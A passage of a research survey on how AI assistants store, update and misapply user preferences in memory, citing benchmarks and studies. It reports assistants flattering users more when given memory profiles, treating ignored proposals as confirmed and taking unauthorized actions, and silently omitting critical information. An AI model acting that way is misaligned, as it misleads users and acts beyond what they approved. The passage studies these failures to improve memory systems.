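One response is to store the scope of each rule along with the rule. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns users' corrections of an agent into rules with conditions and exceptions, and removes a rule only when the user retracts it. Where possible, software also checks the agent's work against the rules. On 29 checks drawn from real coding sessions, six models followed the users' preferences 54% of the time when given the relevant rules in plain language, and 70% with scoped rules and checking. The comparison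 doesn't separate the benefit of recording scope from the benefit of checking, and following an established correction is only part of keeping up with change.

### Changes that users state

Experiments on changing preferences help show how far the results on permissions carry over. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user explicitly state changes in preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. The model could see the full history and had to give the current preference.

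Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered with an old preference in 76% to 95% of cases when the conversation mentioned that preference again shortly before the question. Some of those mentions could be read as the user renewing the preference, but the rate was still 26% when the text marked them as history. The model's internal activity still contained the current preference when it answered with an old one. In those cases, a simple classifier trained on that activity gave the right value an average probability of 85%.

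Larger models did far better with a moderate number of changes. In a related test, GPT-4o never returned an old preference. Four reasoning models chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 planning prompts whose constraints changed along the way. But when Guo and colleagues used logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current contents correctly in only nine of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both got all 40 right when shown the final state.

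In those logs, each operation depends on the result of earlier ones, so finding the last mention of an item isn't enough. Users' preferences seldom depend on each other this way, so the planning results are a better guide to what an email assistant faces. A strong model that can see the whole conversation will probably handle the user's remarks about Priya. The risk is greater when the assistant works from a memory state that has lost the order or scope of those remarks.

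### Changes that users leave unsaid

People often reveal a change without announcing it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions having broken a leg. The researchers tested each scenario with three kinds of request. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested with the full history, scored as follows:

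| Request | Both remarks concern the same thing | One change has consequences for another |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new situation without mentioning it | 71% | 55% |

The model usually identified the change when asked about it, but if the user requested a bicycle maintenance plan "since I ride every day", it tended to accept the outdated claim. Real requests often contain assumptions like this, so testing a model with direct questions about the user overstates how well it will apply that information.

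Memory systems seldom marked the old information as outdated. When new evidence arrived, LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, retrieved the old entry in 60.5% of cases. It flagged only 3.3% of these entries for an update, so both versions usually stayed in memory.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, a system that reviews its stored beliefs as each conversation comes in. It looks for every belief that a new remark might affect, then keeps it, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68%. Most of the gain came from answering direct questions and rejecting false assumptions. On ordinary requests that depended on the new situation, CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with the full history.

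It isn't always clear that an assistant should discard an old belief. In another scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. This is meant to show that the user has moved, but the user could be on vacation. A sensible assistant would treat the old address as doubtful, as CUPMEM can, and ask before relying on it.

HorizonBench shows how hard such inferences are. Its simulated users mention life events but not the preferences that changed as a result. In the main test of 25 models, the most accurate, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of 4,245 questions correctly. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly, but the average difference was small: the outdated preference made up 29% of wrong answers, compared with an expected 25%. Accuracy was only 2.7 points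 lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The main difficulty was therefore working out users' preferences at all, whether or not they had changed.

Search didn't help, because a user talking about a promotion doesn't mention the preference it affects. Keyword search found the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking passages at random. People could usually infer the new preference when they had the right evidence. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

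Real-life events change preferences less often than such tests might suggest. To calibrate the benchmark, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences that a planned event might affect, before and after it happened. After 17.5% of events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that rewrote its notes after every promotion or house move would often replace preferences that had hardly changed. It would do better to keep the old preference, note that it may be out of date, and ask the next time it matters. The user would then state any change explicitly, and models handle stated changes much better than unstated ones.

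## User profiles carried between conversations

An assistant can treat an old preference as doubtful only if its notes show when and how it learned the preference. Systems often lose these details when they turn conversations into a *profile*, the memory of one user that an assistant carries between conversations.

### From conversations to a profile

Most systems that build profiles work in five steps:

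1. **Extract.** A language model reads new messages and writes candidate facts about the user, such as "prefers short emails".
2. **Merge.** The system compares each candidate with similar entries it already has. It then adds the candidate, combines it with an old entry, replaces the old entry or drops the candidate.
3. **Store.** The system saves the result, usually as a sentence of plain text.
4. **Retrieve.** When the user makes a new request, the system looks for entries that seem related to it.
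5. **Insert.** The software puts those entries into the prompt, where the model reads them along with the request.

Parts of this design go back to two research projects from 2023. Generative Agents simulated the inhabitants of a small town, each with a log of its observations. The software retrieved entries by how recent, important and relevant they were. A model also generated conclusions from the log and stored them with pointers to the supporting entries. MemGPT treated the context window like a computer's main memory. The model itself moved information between the context window and outside storage, which it could search later.

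Mem0, which its developers described in a 2025 paper, is closer to the five steps. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a store of plain-text entries with metadata. Mem0 can create, update, delete and expand entries, and it checks for conflicts as it merges them.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began as a list of notes. The 2024 version saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. The notes then went out of date. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that builds a profile from many past chats. A much more capable version, released in June 2026, can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

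Users can read and correct a summary of this profile, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit things ChatGPT remembers. If the approval rule is missing from the summary, the user can't tell whether ChatGPT has lost it. A panel under some responses lists the chats, files or emails that ChatGPT drew on, though not always all of them. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they used the old list of saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls its replacement disruptive. Users can switch back to the list where OpenAI offers the option.

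Anthropic's Claude used to summarize conversations after they ended. Since August 2026, it has instead added separate topics to memory during the conversation, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that users can read, edit or delete. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive matters such as health, so a user with a gluten allergy has to change a setting before Claude will remember the allergy when suggesting recipes.

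Each Claude project has its own memory, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user who keeps one client's work in a project can therefore stop Claude from applying that client's rules to other clients. But if the user deletes a conversation, the memory entries made from it remain without the exchange that would explain them. Users can also move memories between Claude and other assistants, but the new assistant doesn't get the conversations that led to those memories.

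Gemini keeps instructions that users save, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" (Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*), separate from what it infers about them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls these inferences "personalised insights" and says that Gemini generates them from past chats. Users can edit a summary of what Gemini has inferred about them. According to a Google help page, Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube with the user's permission. Google says that Gemini decides for each request whether any of this material, including saved instructions, would help. A saved instruction can therefore go unused if Gemini rates it as irrelevant.

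Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the 2025 and 2026 results that OpenAI published from its own tests. ChatGPT's score rose from 68% to 83% for recalling facts, from 55% to 71% for following preferences, and from 52% to 75% for staying accurate as time passes. In 2026, it still failed to follow the user's preference in more than a quarter of the test cases.

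### Ten lines reduced to one sentence

Suppose the email user asks for a reply to Marta, a client, and the assistant drafts four paragraphs. The user says this is a bit long because Marta reads on her phone. The assistant offers two sentences without a greeting, and the user asks for the greeting back. The assistant asks whether all clients should get short emails, and the user says only Marta should, until the launch is over. When the assistant asks about emails on her contract, the user wants those spelled out. The assistant ends the exchange with "Understood, you prefer short emails," which omits the greeting, Marta, the time limit and the exception for her contract.

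The extractor then stores one sentence: "User prefers short emails."

| Detail | In the conversation | What the stored sentence also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Marta only | All clients, or everyone the user writes to |
| Exceptions | Emails about her contract | No exceptions |
| Date | Until the launch | Permanently |
| Strength | A mild complaint | A strict rule |
| Source | One reply, to someone who reads on a phone | A habit seen over many months |
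| Said or inferred | The assistant made the general claim | The user stated it |

If a profile records only that the user likes short emails, the assistant can't tell whether they like to write them or receive them. The profile also lacks the preference's context, exceptions, date and strength, which affect what the user wants. With two possibilities for each of these four details, the entry fits 16 different wishes, and the assistant would need four more bits to identify the right one if all were equally likely. To judge how far to trust the entry, the assistant would also need to know its source and whether the user stated the preference.

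A fuller note would be "Short emails to Marta until the launch, with a greeting; full detail on the contract. User said so, June 3." That takes about 27 tokens instead of seven, so saving space is a poor reason to drop the details.

Later steps can lose details that the extractor kept. Suppose it had stored "short emails to Marta" and "full detail on Marta's contract" as two entries. The merging step might treat them as a contradiction and keep only the newer one. It might also reduce one passing remark and six firm ones to a single "prefers", losing the evidence of how much the user cares. If Marta then asks about payment terms, a search may return the entry about short emails but miss the one about her contract, which doesn't mention payment. Finally, the software inserts the entry into a list of other memories, and the *PairPref* tests showed that models often apply listed preferences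 when they should set them aside.

### Testing each step separately

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a memory system failed at extraction, updating or answering, so Chen and colleagues built a test that scores each step separately. They generated life stories and conversations for 20 simulated users, about 160,000 tokens per user, and listed 14,948 memories that a system should extract. After each session that contained such memories or questions, they checked the system's entries and had GPT-4o answer questions using the entries the system retrieved.

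| System | Expected memories extracted | Extracted memories that were accurate | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Zep | – | – | 47% | 55% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 16% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 53% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 5% | 35% |

(Zep offers no way to list what it extracted from a session.)

Most failed updates were omissions. Mem0 missed 74% of the updates and made fewer than 1% incorrectly. Chen and colleagues attribute the omissions mainly to failed extraction, because a system can't update an entry it never made. The systems did better on important memories. Weighting memories by importance raised Mem0's extraction score from 43% to 65%.

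MemOS found the most memories partly by saving far more than it should have, with 71,793 entries, nearly five times the number expected. In the test conversations, the assistant also made false statements about the user that the user didn't confirm. MemOS saved 55% of these and Mem0 saved 43%. In one case, the assistant said that friends named Linda and Mark had supported the user. The user replied that it was Linda and Joseph, but the stored memory still named Mark. In another case, a user who had become fascinated by parrots mentioned having once disliked them, and the system stored "Dislikes parrots".

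The ranking deserves some caution because at least three of the researchers also helped develop MemOS. In a longer version of the test, which added irrelevant conversations to reach a million tokens per user, Mem0's extraction score fell from 43% to 3% while MemOS's rose to 82%. A drop that large may partly reflect how the researchers ran Mem0.

### Recalling a fact or acting on a wish

LoCoMo, the test that memory companies quote most often, measures recall. Its conversations are between two simulated people, not a user and an assistant. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) explains that software generates them from character descriptions and a timeline of events, and that people check them for consistency. Of the usual 1,540 questions, 841 need a single fact, 282 combine several, 321 concern time and 96 draw on general knowledge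 (*AMA*, 2026). The conversations average 16,600 tokens, under 2% of a million-token context window. Current models could read a whole conversation at once, so a high score doesn't show that a system can handle years of history.

*LongMemEval* (2024) is closer to real use because its conversations are between a user and an assistant. The usual version pairs each of 500 questions with about 115,000 tokens of history. It tests five abilities: extracting information, combining sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published scores of 68% to 85% for memory systems. It objects that every correct answer is a fact someone stated in the conversation, which is nearly right, though 30 of the 500 questions concern preferences.

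PersonaMem comes closer to testing action by having a model read a simulated user's history and choose the reply that suits the user best. The original version covers 20 personas, whose preferences are mostly explicit and sometimes change. Lin and colleagues found that models scored around 60% with the full history, but even these scores probably overstate how well the models would serve the user, because recognizing a suitable reply is easier than producing one.

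Scores from different companies are hard to compare. In 2025 the companies behind Mem0 and Zep publicly disputed each other's LoCoMo results. *AMA* describes LoCoMo as having ten conversations, while *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes it as having 50, averaging 9,200 tokens. Another model usually grades the answers, and its instructions vary between studies. A company that tests its rivals' products also decides how to set them up, so evaluations by researchers who don't sell a memory system are more trustworthy.

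### Wishes that users never state

People mostly use assistants to get things done, and reveal their preferences along the way. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 such users. A user might ask for help polishing an email that happens to mention where they like to eat. When the user later makes a related request, the model has to choose among four reasonable replies, only one of which fits that user.

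Six OpenAI models from 2025 chose correctly 37% to 48% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. The results depended strongly on how typical the preference was:

| Preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matches a stereotype of people like the user | 49% |
| Neutral | 42% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33% |

The models seem to have relied partly on assumptions about what such people usually want, and a profile built this way would be least accurate for the users who most need one.

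Models did even worse at distinguishing the user's preferences from other people's. They inferred the user's own preferences correctly 42% of the time, but handled only 17.5% of cases correctly when the preference belonged to someone else, such as the writer of a message the user had pasted in. This is a serious problem for an email assistant, because most of what it reads is written by other people.

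In PersonaMem-v2, cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, so interpretation was a bigger obstacle than length. Li and colleagues, however, found with Locomo-Plus that models became much worse at respecting implied constraints as a dialogue grew longer, though they still recalled simple facts. The results may differ because the irrelevant conversations in PersonaMem-v2 were mostly about programming and mathematics, which are easy to tell apart from a user's personal remarks.

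Behavior without words is even weaker evidence. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) created 200 synthetic users from over a million social media events, resampled from real people's activity. Only about 5% of the events were explicit signals such as likes or comments. Nearly 64% were skipped posts, and a user may skip a post out of dislike or because they are in a hurry.

The researchers counted each explicit event that supported a preference as one point and each implicit event as half a point. They accepted a preference as lasting at 20 points of explicit evidence or 50 points of implicit evidence, which is 20 likes or 100 lingering views. They chose these thresholds by trial, so the exact numbers are not definitive. But an email assistant will rarely see 100 edits that bear on one preference, and asking the user once would be much faster.

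### Storing excerpts or conclusions

A system can store what the user said and did, or what it concluded from that. Jiang and colleagues, who work at Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, compared both approaches on histories of about 400,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 used the full history, a written memory that a model kept updating, Mem0, or a search through the raw records:

| Task | Full history | Written memory | Mem0 | Search of raw records |
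|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question to suit the user | 47% | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| Follow a preference that has changed | 73% | 80% | 57% | 68% |
| Serve a motive the user never stated | 56% | 51% | 58% | 66% |
| Answer a general question without bringing up the user's tastes | 85% | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| Find an item the user vaguely remembers | 49% | 6% | 26% | 56% |
| All tasks | 53% | 49% | 49% | 53% |

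The written memory and Mem0 read 4,000 to 5,000 tokens per request, compared with 417,000 for the full history, and lost four or five points overall. This result is better evidence about Mem0 than its collapse in HaluMem, because the researchers weren't testing a rival product of their own.

Stored conclusions worked well for broad preferences but were nearly useless for finding a particular item. Raw records worked best for serving motives the user hadn't stated, perhaps because the model could look for evidence that had seemed unimportant when earlier notes were written. The written memory and Mem0 both store conclusions, but their scores on changed preferences differed by 23 points, so how a system updates its conclusions can matter more than whether it stores them.

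Having a profile also led GPT-5.5 to bring up the user's tastes where they didn't belong. Its score for leaving them out of answers to general questions fell from 85% to 78% with the written memory. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, that score rose from 75% to 78%. Gemini's overall score also rose with the written memory, from 48% to 52%, so a summary again did better than the full history.

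The raw-record search used a different agent setup from the other methods, so the table isn't a pure comparison of excerpts with conclusions. Lin and colleagues' experiment comes closer because it gave the ledger of notes and the search for raw passages the same amount of space. The passages did better on LoCoMo's factual questions and the ledger did better on PersonaMem, but using both beat either alone.

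A system can also use its conclusions about a user to find excerpts from past conversations. LongMemEval found that adding extracted facts to the index of past conversations improved both search and answers. For Marta, the entry "prefers short emails" could lead the assistant back to the ten lines that produced it. The assistant would then see the exception for her contract before drafting a reply about payment terms.

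## How a wrong reading of a user sustains itself

The assistant wrote the entry "User prefers short emails" after generalizing from one reply to Marta. Suppose it now keeps every email draft short. The user would like more detail in most of them, but usually adds a sentence or sends the draft as it is. The assistant treats each draft sent without complaint as evidence that the user likes short emails. This evidence is poor because the entry shaped the drafts the user is reacting to.

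A *misreading* is a mistaken belief about what the user wants that the assistant acts on. It can sustain itself when the system stores a guess as a fact, the assistant bases later replies on it, and the assistant then counts the user's reactions to those replies as support for the guess.

### Learning the wrong lesson from silence

Suppose a user dislikes short answers but complains about only 20% of them. The assistant is unsure whether the user likes short answers. It assumes that a user who dislikes them would complain about half of them, and that a user who likes them would still complain about 10% for other reasons.

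The *log-odds* of the wrong reading are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the right one. By Bayes' rule, each reaction changes the log-odds by a fixed amount:

- No complaint adds ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59.
- A complaint adds ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61.

The average change per answer is 0.8 × 0.59 − 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.15, in favor of the wrong reading. If the assistant starts undecided, then after 20 answers and four complaints it is 95% sure that the user likes short answers.

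The assistant's arithmetic is correct, but it expects too many complaints from a dissatisfied user, so this user looks satisfied. The assistant's belief would move toward the truth only if the user complained about more than 27% of the short answers. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) studies learners of this kind, whose model of the world leaves out the truth, and points out that their beliefs can stay wrong even if they keep experimenting.

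If the assistant had assumed the true complaint rate of 20%, the log-odds of the wrong reading would have fallen slowly, by 0.044 per answer.

Whether the assistant can recover from a wrong reading depends on what its memory keeps. Suppose 100 short answers have drawn 20 complaints, and the developer then corrects the assumption about how often users complain. If the assistant stored "20 complaints in 100 short answers", which takes about ten tokens, it can redo the calculation and find odds of 85 to 1 against the wrong reading. It can't do this from a summary that reads only "User likes short answers". Storing its confidence wouldn't help much either. By then the odds in favor of the wrong reading are over two million to one, and each further answer would lower the natural log of those odds by only 0.044, so it would take more than 330 answers to bring them back to even.

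The assistant could also vary the length of its answers and compare the complaint rates, without assuming anything about how often users complain. But reliably telling a 20% complaint rate from a 10% one takes about 200 answers of each length, so asking the user would be much quicker.

### Four errors and how they end

| Error | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The summary drops "Do nothing until I approve" | The user states the rule again |
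| False entry | The system stores the assistant's suggestion as the user's wish | The user contradicts it |
| Over-generalization | "Short emails to Marta" becomes "short emails" | Somebody notices an exception |
| A reading that removes its own evidence | The assistant never offers a longer draft | The assistant offers the alternative or asks |

A user who knows that a summary omitted a rule can restore it in one sentence, but later summaries will not restore it on their own. Contradicting a false entry should also be enough to correct it, unless the system wrongly ranks the entry above the user's later remarks. Over-generalizations are harder to spot because they are right some of the time. A user who lengthens a draft to a lawyer may think of this as fixing one email and not mention the rule that made the draft too short.

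A wrong reading can last indefinitely when the user never gets the chance to show a different preference. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the same problem in games. Players learn nothing about actions they never take, so they judge those actions by beliefs they formed while taking others.

An assistant can get stuck this way even if each choice is sensible. If it is 90% sure that the user prefers short drafts, a short draft is the better choice for the next email and every one after it. Over 100 emails, it expects to get the length right 90 times. It would expect to be right nearly every time if it showed both lengths once and then followed the user's choice, but an assistant that considers only the next email has no reason to show both.

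### What a stored note does to one answer

Most experiments on stored user context test only one step of the loop, by measuring how a note changes a single later answer.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too readily. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary requests, about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A judge model counted the answers that didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile made from it:

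| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversation | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For three models, the profile increased sycophancy far more than the conversation it came from did. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may account for much of the difference. Unrelated conversations also raised the rate, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The students' histories built up over two weeks, but the sycophantic answers were never added to them, so the experiment can't show whether sycophancy grows.

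Compression can also keep a user's mistake while dropping the correction. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), simulated users stated a mistaken belief in one conversation, and a model later answered a question on which that belief would mislead it. GPT-5.2 was given moral dilemmas that it had answered correctly without any history. With the full conversation, it switched to the user's mistaken view 6% of the time, compared with 18% with Zep's memory, 34% with MemOS and 41% with Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rate stayed below 4% with all three memory systems.

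With Mem0, the rate was about the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken moral view (44%) or criticized it (42%), but it dropped to 7% if the user then admitted the mistake. Mem0 had recorded what the user said but not how the assistant replied.

*Remembered as Brief* tested a note much like the email user's. For each of its 100 everyday questions, there is information the user needs for safety, money or a sound decision. Adding "Prefers short, simple answers" to memory raised the share of answers that left out something critical from 4–16%, depending on the model, to 12–64%. In 78–96% of these cases, the answer gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers could still include the critical information. For example, when a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted the warning about distance into 23 words.

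The same benchmark shows models over-generalizing. In a chat about a task like filling in a parking form, a user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers. The models nearly always recorded this in their notes, often as a general trait. Four of the five models then left out critical information more often when answering unrelated questions, by 5 to 14 points. Much of this increase may come from having any earlier chat in memory, since only DeepSeek V4 Pro did clearly worse after the chat with the remark than after the same chat without it.

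Other benchmarks also look at single answers. *OP-Bench* (2026) has 1,700 cases of *over-personalization*, in which an assistant brings up irrelevant personal details, repeats them or agrees too readily. The problem was widespread once models had a memory. Existing methods for correcting answers afterwards helped only a little and often made useful personalization worse. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) adds that sycophancy from memory can occur even when the user's current message contains no opinion, because the opinion comes from an old note. *PersistBench* (2026) includes sycophancy that goes beyond agreeing with stored beliefs, such as flattering the user's self-image or deferring to expertise the user once claimed. The stale memories that Chao and colleagues studied, such as a daily cycling habit that ended with a broken leg, likewise affected one later request at a time.

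### Errors that last

The best evidence of a loop over time comes from Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026). *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* simulated 300 users, each of whom had 80 sessions with an assistant. After every session, a model added a summary to the assistant's memory. The researchers tracked 24 facts about each user, such as occupation and household size.

The assistant carried a wrong fact over from an earlier session in about 3% of its replies, often by taking it for granted. Users corrected 31% of these errors. In 45% of cases, the next summary included the wrong fact uncorrected, although the prompt limited summaries to what the user had said. In 33% of cases, the model inferred the same wrong fact again when the researchers next tested it, up to five sessions later.

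Kaneko and colleagues also tested whether the loop strengthens itself. For ten sessions, they removed every mention of certain facts from the assistant's replies. Users' first-time disclosures of those facts then fell by 36%. This was 2.3 times the drop predicted from the effect on the user's next message alone, so each mention must also have led to later ones. Most of the facts in this loop were correct, and none was a preference. The experiment shows that mentions lead to more mentions and that some errors survive, but not that an assistant grows steadily more confident in a wrong preference.

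Wrong inferences can also pile up. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a person and asked them to do tasks such as choosing a birthday gift. Between 35% and 49% of what the models wrote about the person had no support in the facts, though some tasks, such as describing the person's apartment, practically required invention. In an eight-round pilot, GPT-5.5's stored inferences grew from about 18 to 125. No model withdrew an inference because a later remark contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. But the pilot had only two users, and the prompt told the models to keep earlier entries.

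A false entry in an assistant's memory can last into a later session and affect what the assistant does. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an assistant propose a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking, which the user either accepted or ignored by changing the subject. When two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept an ignored proposal, they stored it as confirmed or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. They acted on ignored proposals 4 to 14 percentage points more often with memory on than with it off. The study does not show that false entries get stronger. Assistants have many chances to make this error, since users in a collection of real chats did not respond to 24% of the assistant's proposals.

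### How long correction takes

Suppose that a user objects on a fraction c of the occasions when a misreading affects them, and that the system keeps the objection with probability s. Each occasion then has a probability cs of ending the error, so correction takes

1/(cs)

occasions on average. If the user objects a fifth of the time and the system keeps half the objections, that is 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10. About one misreading in eight would survive 20 occasions.

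The formula assumes that one kept objection is enough to correct a wrong reading. One wasn't enough for the user who disliked short answers, because the assistant weighed each complaint against the many times the user hadn't complained. If a user says outright "I don't like short answers", the assistant should replace the entry rather than count the remark as one more complaint.

Systems lose objections partly because people don't announce them. *Decision Context* (2026) gives the example "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts", a correction that looks like a casual remark. *MindMemOS* (2026) therefore looks for corrections in what users say about the assistant's work, as well as in direct requests to change its memory, and tries to judge whether each one should last. Errors are also more likely to persist when users give up objecting. If the system has an even chance of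 keeping each objection and the user stops after three, there is a one in eight chance that the error is never corrected.

Users won't object to errors they can't see, so the silent omissions in *Remembered as Brief* are hard to correct. Telling the models to say when they had left something out reduced silent omissions to between 2% and 8% of answers. Most of the missing information was still left out, but users could now ask for it. Having the models list the essential points before considering the user's profile restored more of the content in four of the five models.

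Correcting an assistant can also reduce the user's privacy. In one version of the 80-session simulation, users were told not to state personal facts. If a user without health insurance declined to discuss it, the model's next guess was right 41% of the time, compared with 27% otherwise. For insured users, declining lowered accuracy from 90% to 71%. The model seems to have treated a refusal as a sign that the user had no insurance.

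Kaneko and colleagues got better results by changing the assistant's replies. They told it not to state or assume personal facts that the user hadn't raised. The share of replies mentioning such facts fell from 54% to 12%, and the replies were just as helpful. This works for facts that an assistant can leave unsaid, but a belief about how long emails should be affects every draft, whether or not the assistant mentions it.

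### Asking, and what it costs

A question can end a misreading at once. Whether it is worth asking depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong and how long the error would last. If there is a 20% chance that it has misread the user, and misreadings last ten emails on average, not asking will lead to two bad emails on average. The assistant should ask if the interruption would bother the user less than those emails would. However, if it has mistaken silence for approval and become 95% sure of its reading, it will expect only half a bad email and may see no reason to ask.

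*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) measured a less obvious drawback of asking users questions. In the trial, 180 people used an assistant for decisions such as choosing an apartment, and half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault if a question had covered that part of the decision. A question may therefore settle one preference while making the user less likely to object to other mistakes. If answering a question lowered the objection rate from 20% to 10%, other misreadings would last 20 occasions instead of 10.

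People miss many errors even without such questions. In a pilot for the trial, only six of 21 people noticed a broken requirement, and one noticed a factual error.

The trial didn't measure how disruptive interruptions are, since the participants had nothing else to do. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clarifying questions increased trust but required more mental effort. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times an agent can interrupt the user with questions. Professional annotators compared how burdensome simulated conversations seemed, which is weak evidence about how a question feels to someone in the middle of other work. An email assistant can make its questions less disruptive by asking them when the user is already reviewing a draft.

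### Editing, sources and expiry dates

Users can also correct the memory itself. *MemoSync* (2026) gives programmers a sidebar where they can see and change what a coding agent remembers. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a long-running study of a companion chatbot, recommended letting users edit entries, mark events as completed and remove wrong assumptions. A system should almost never lose a correction made this way. But as *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out, users still have to notice and repair bad entries one at a time. Few people will read through 125 inferences about themselves to find the wrong ones.

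Recording the *provenance* of each entry, or where it came from, makes this easier for both the user and the assistant. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each claim with the observations behind it, so the assistant can tell a preference the user has stated repeatedly from a guess based on one choice. Sun and colleagues, in their work on invented profiles, recommend labeling each entry as stated, inferred from evidence or generated without evidence. When they asked models to list their inferences along with the evidence, the judge found fewer than 5% of the inferences incorrect.

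To deal with ignored proposals, Chen and colleagues added a ledger of who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it and where it applied. Software checked the ledger before any consequential action. With one memory system, this reduced unauthorized actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. But the models still struggled with pairs of cases in which the user had accepted a proposal in one case and ignored the same proposal in the other. DeepSeek acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one in only 36% of pairs, and Qwen did so in only 51%.

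If the user never objects, a misreading could last forever, but an entry that expires after 20 uses can do harm only 20 times. Expiry helps less when users do object. With the earlier figures of 20% and one half, the 20-use limit would shorten the average misreading from ten occasions to 8.8.

Expiry dates are suitable for guesses but not for standing instructions such as the approval rule. When a guess expires, the assistant should ask the user about it or offer the alternative. Otherwise, it may draw the same conclusion from the user's silence again.

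## Training summarizers to keep what users care about

Correcting a wrong entry fixes one memory, but the compressor that wrote it can make the same mistake again. A developer can instead train the compressor with *reinforcement learning*. The agent attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to write what it wrote in the better attempts, including the summaries.

### Reinforcing summaries that lead to success

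*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about documents too long for its context window. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and rewrites a memory of about 1,000 tokens after each piece. After the last piece, it answers using only the question and the memory.

The model attempts each question several times. An attempt scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 if wrong, and its *advantage* is its score minus the average score for that question. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Every version of the memory in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, and training makes text with a positive advantage more likely.

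A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 81% of questions correctly when documents were 7,000 tokens long and 72% when they were 3.5 million. It did no worse when all the key facts were in the first fifth of the document, the part of a history where ordinary compressors lose the most rules. But the model had the question in its input while processing the document, so it could select the facts relevant to that question.

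In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train the agent that reads the summaries. A separate model, trained on more than 9,000 examples from a stronger model, wrote them. On a Chinese web-search benchmark, the smallest agent's success rate rose from 8% without summaries to 14% with them, and to 21% after training to work from them. An agent trained to search without summaries reached 17% when given them, so much of the gain from training came from learning to search.

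### Matching what the agent would have done

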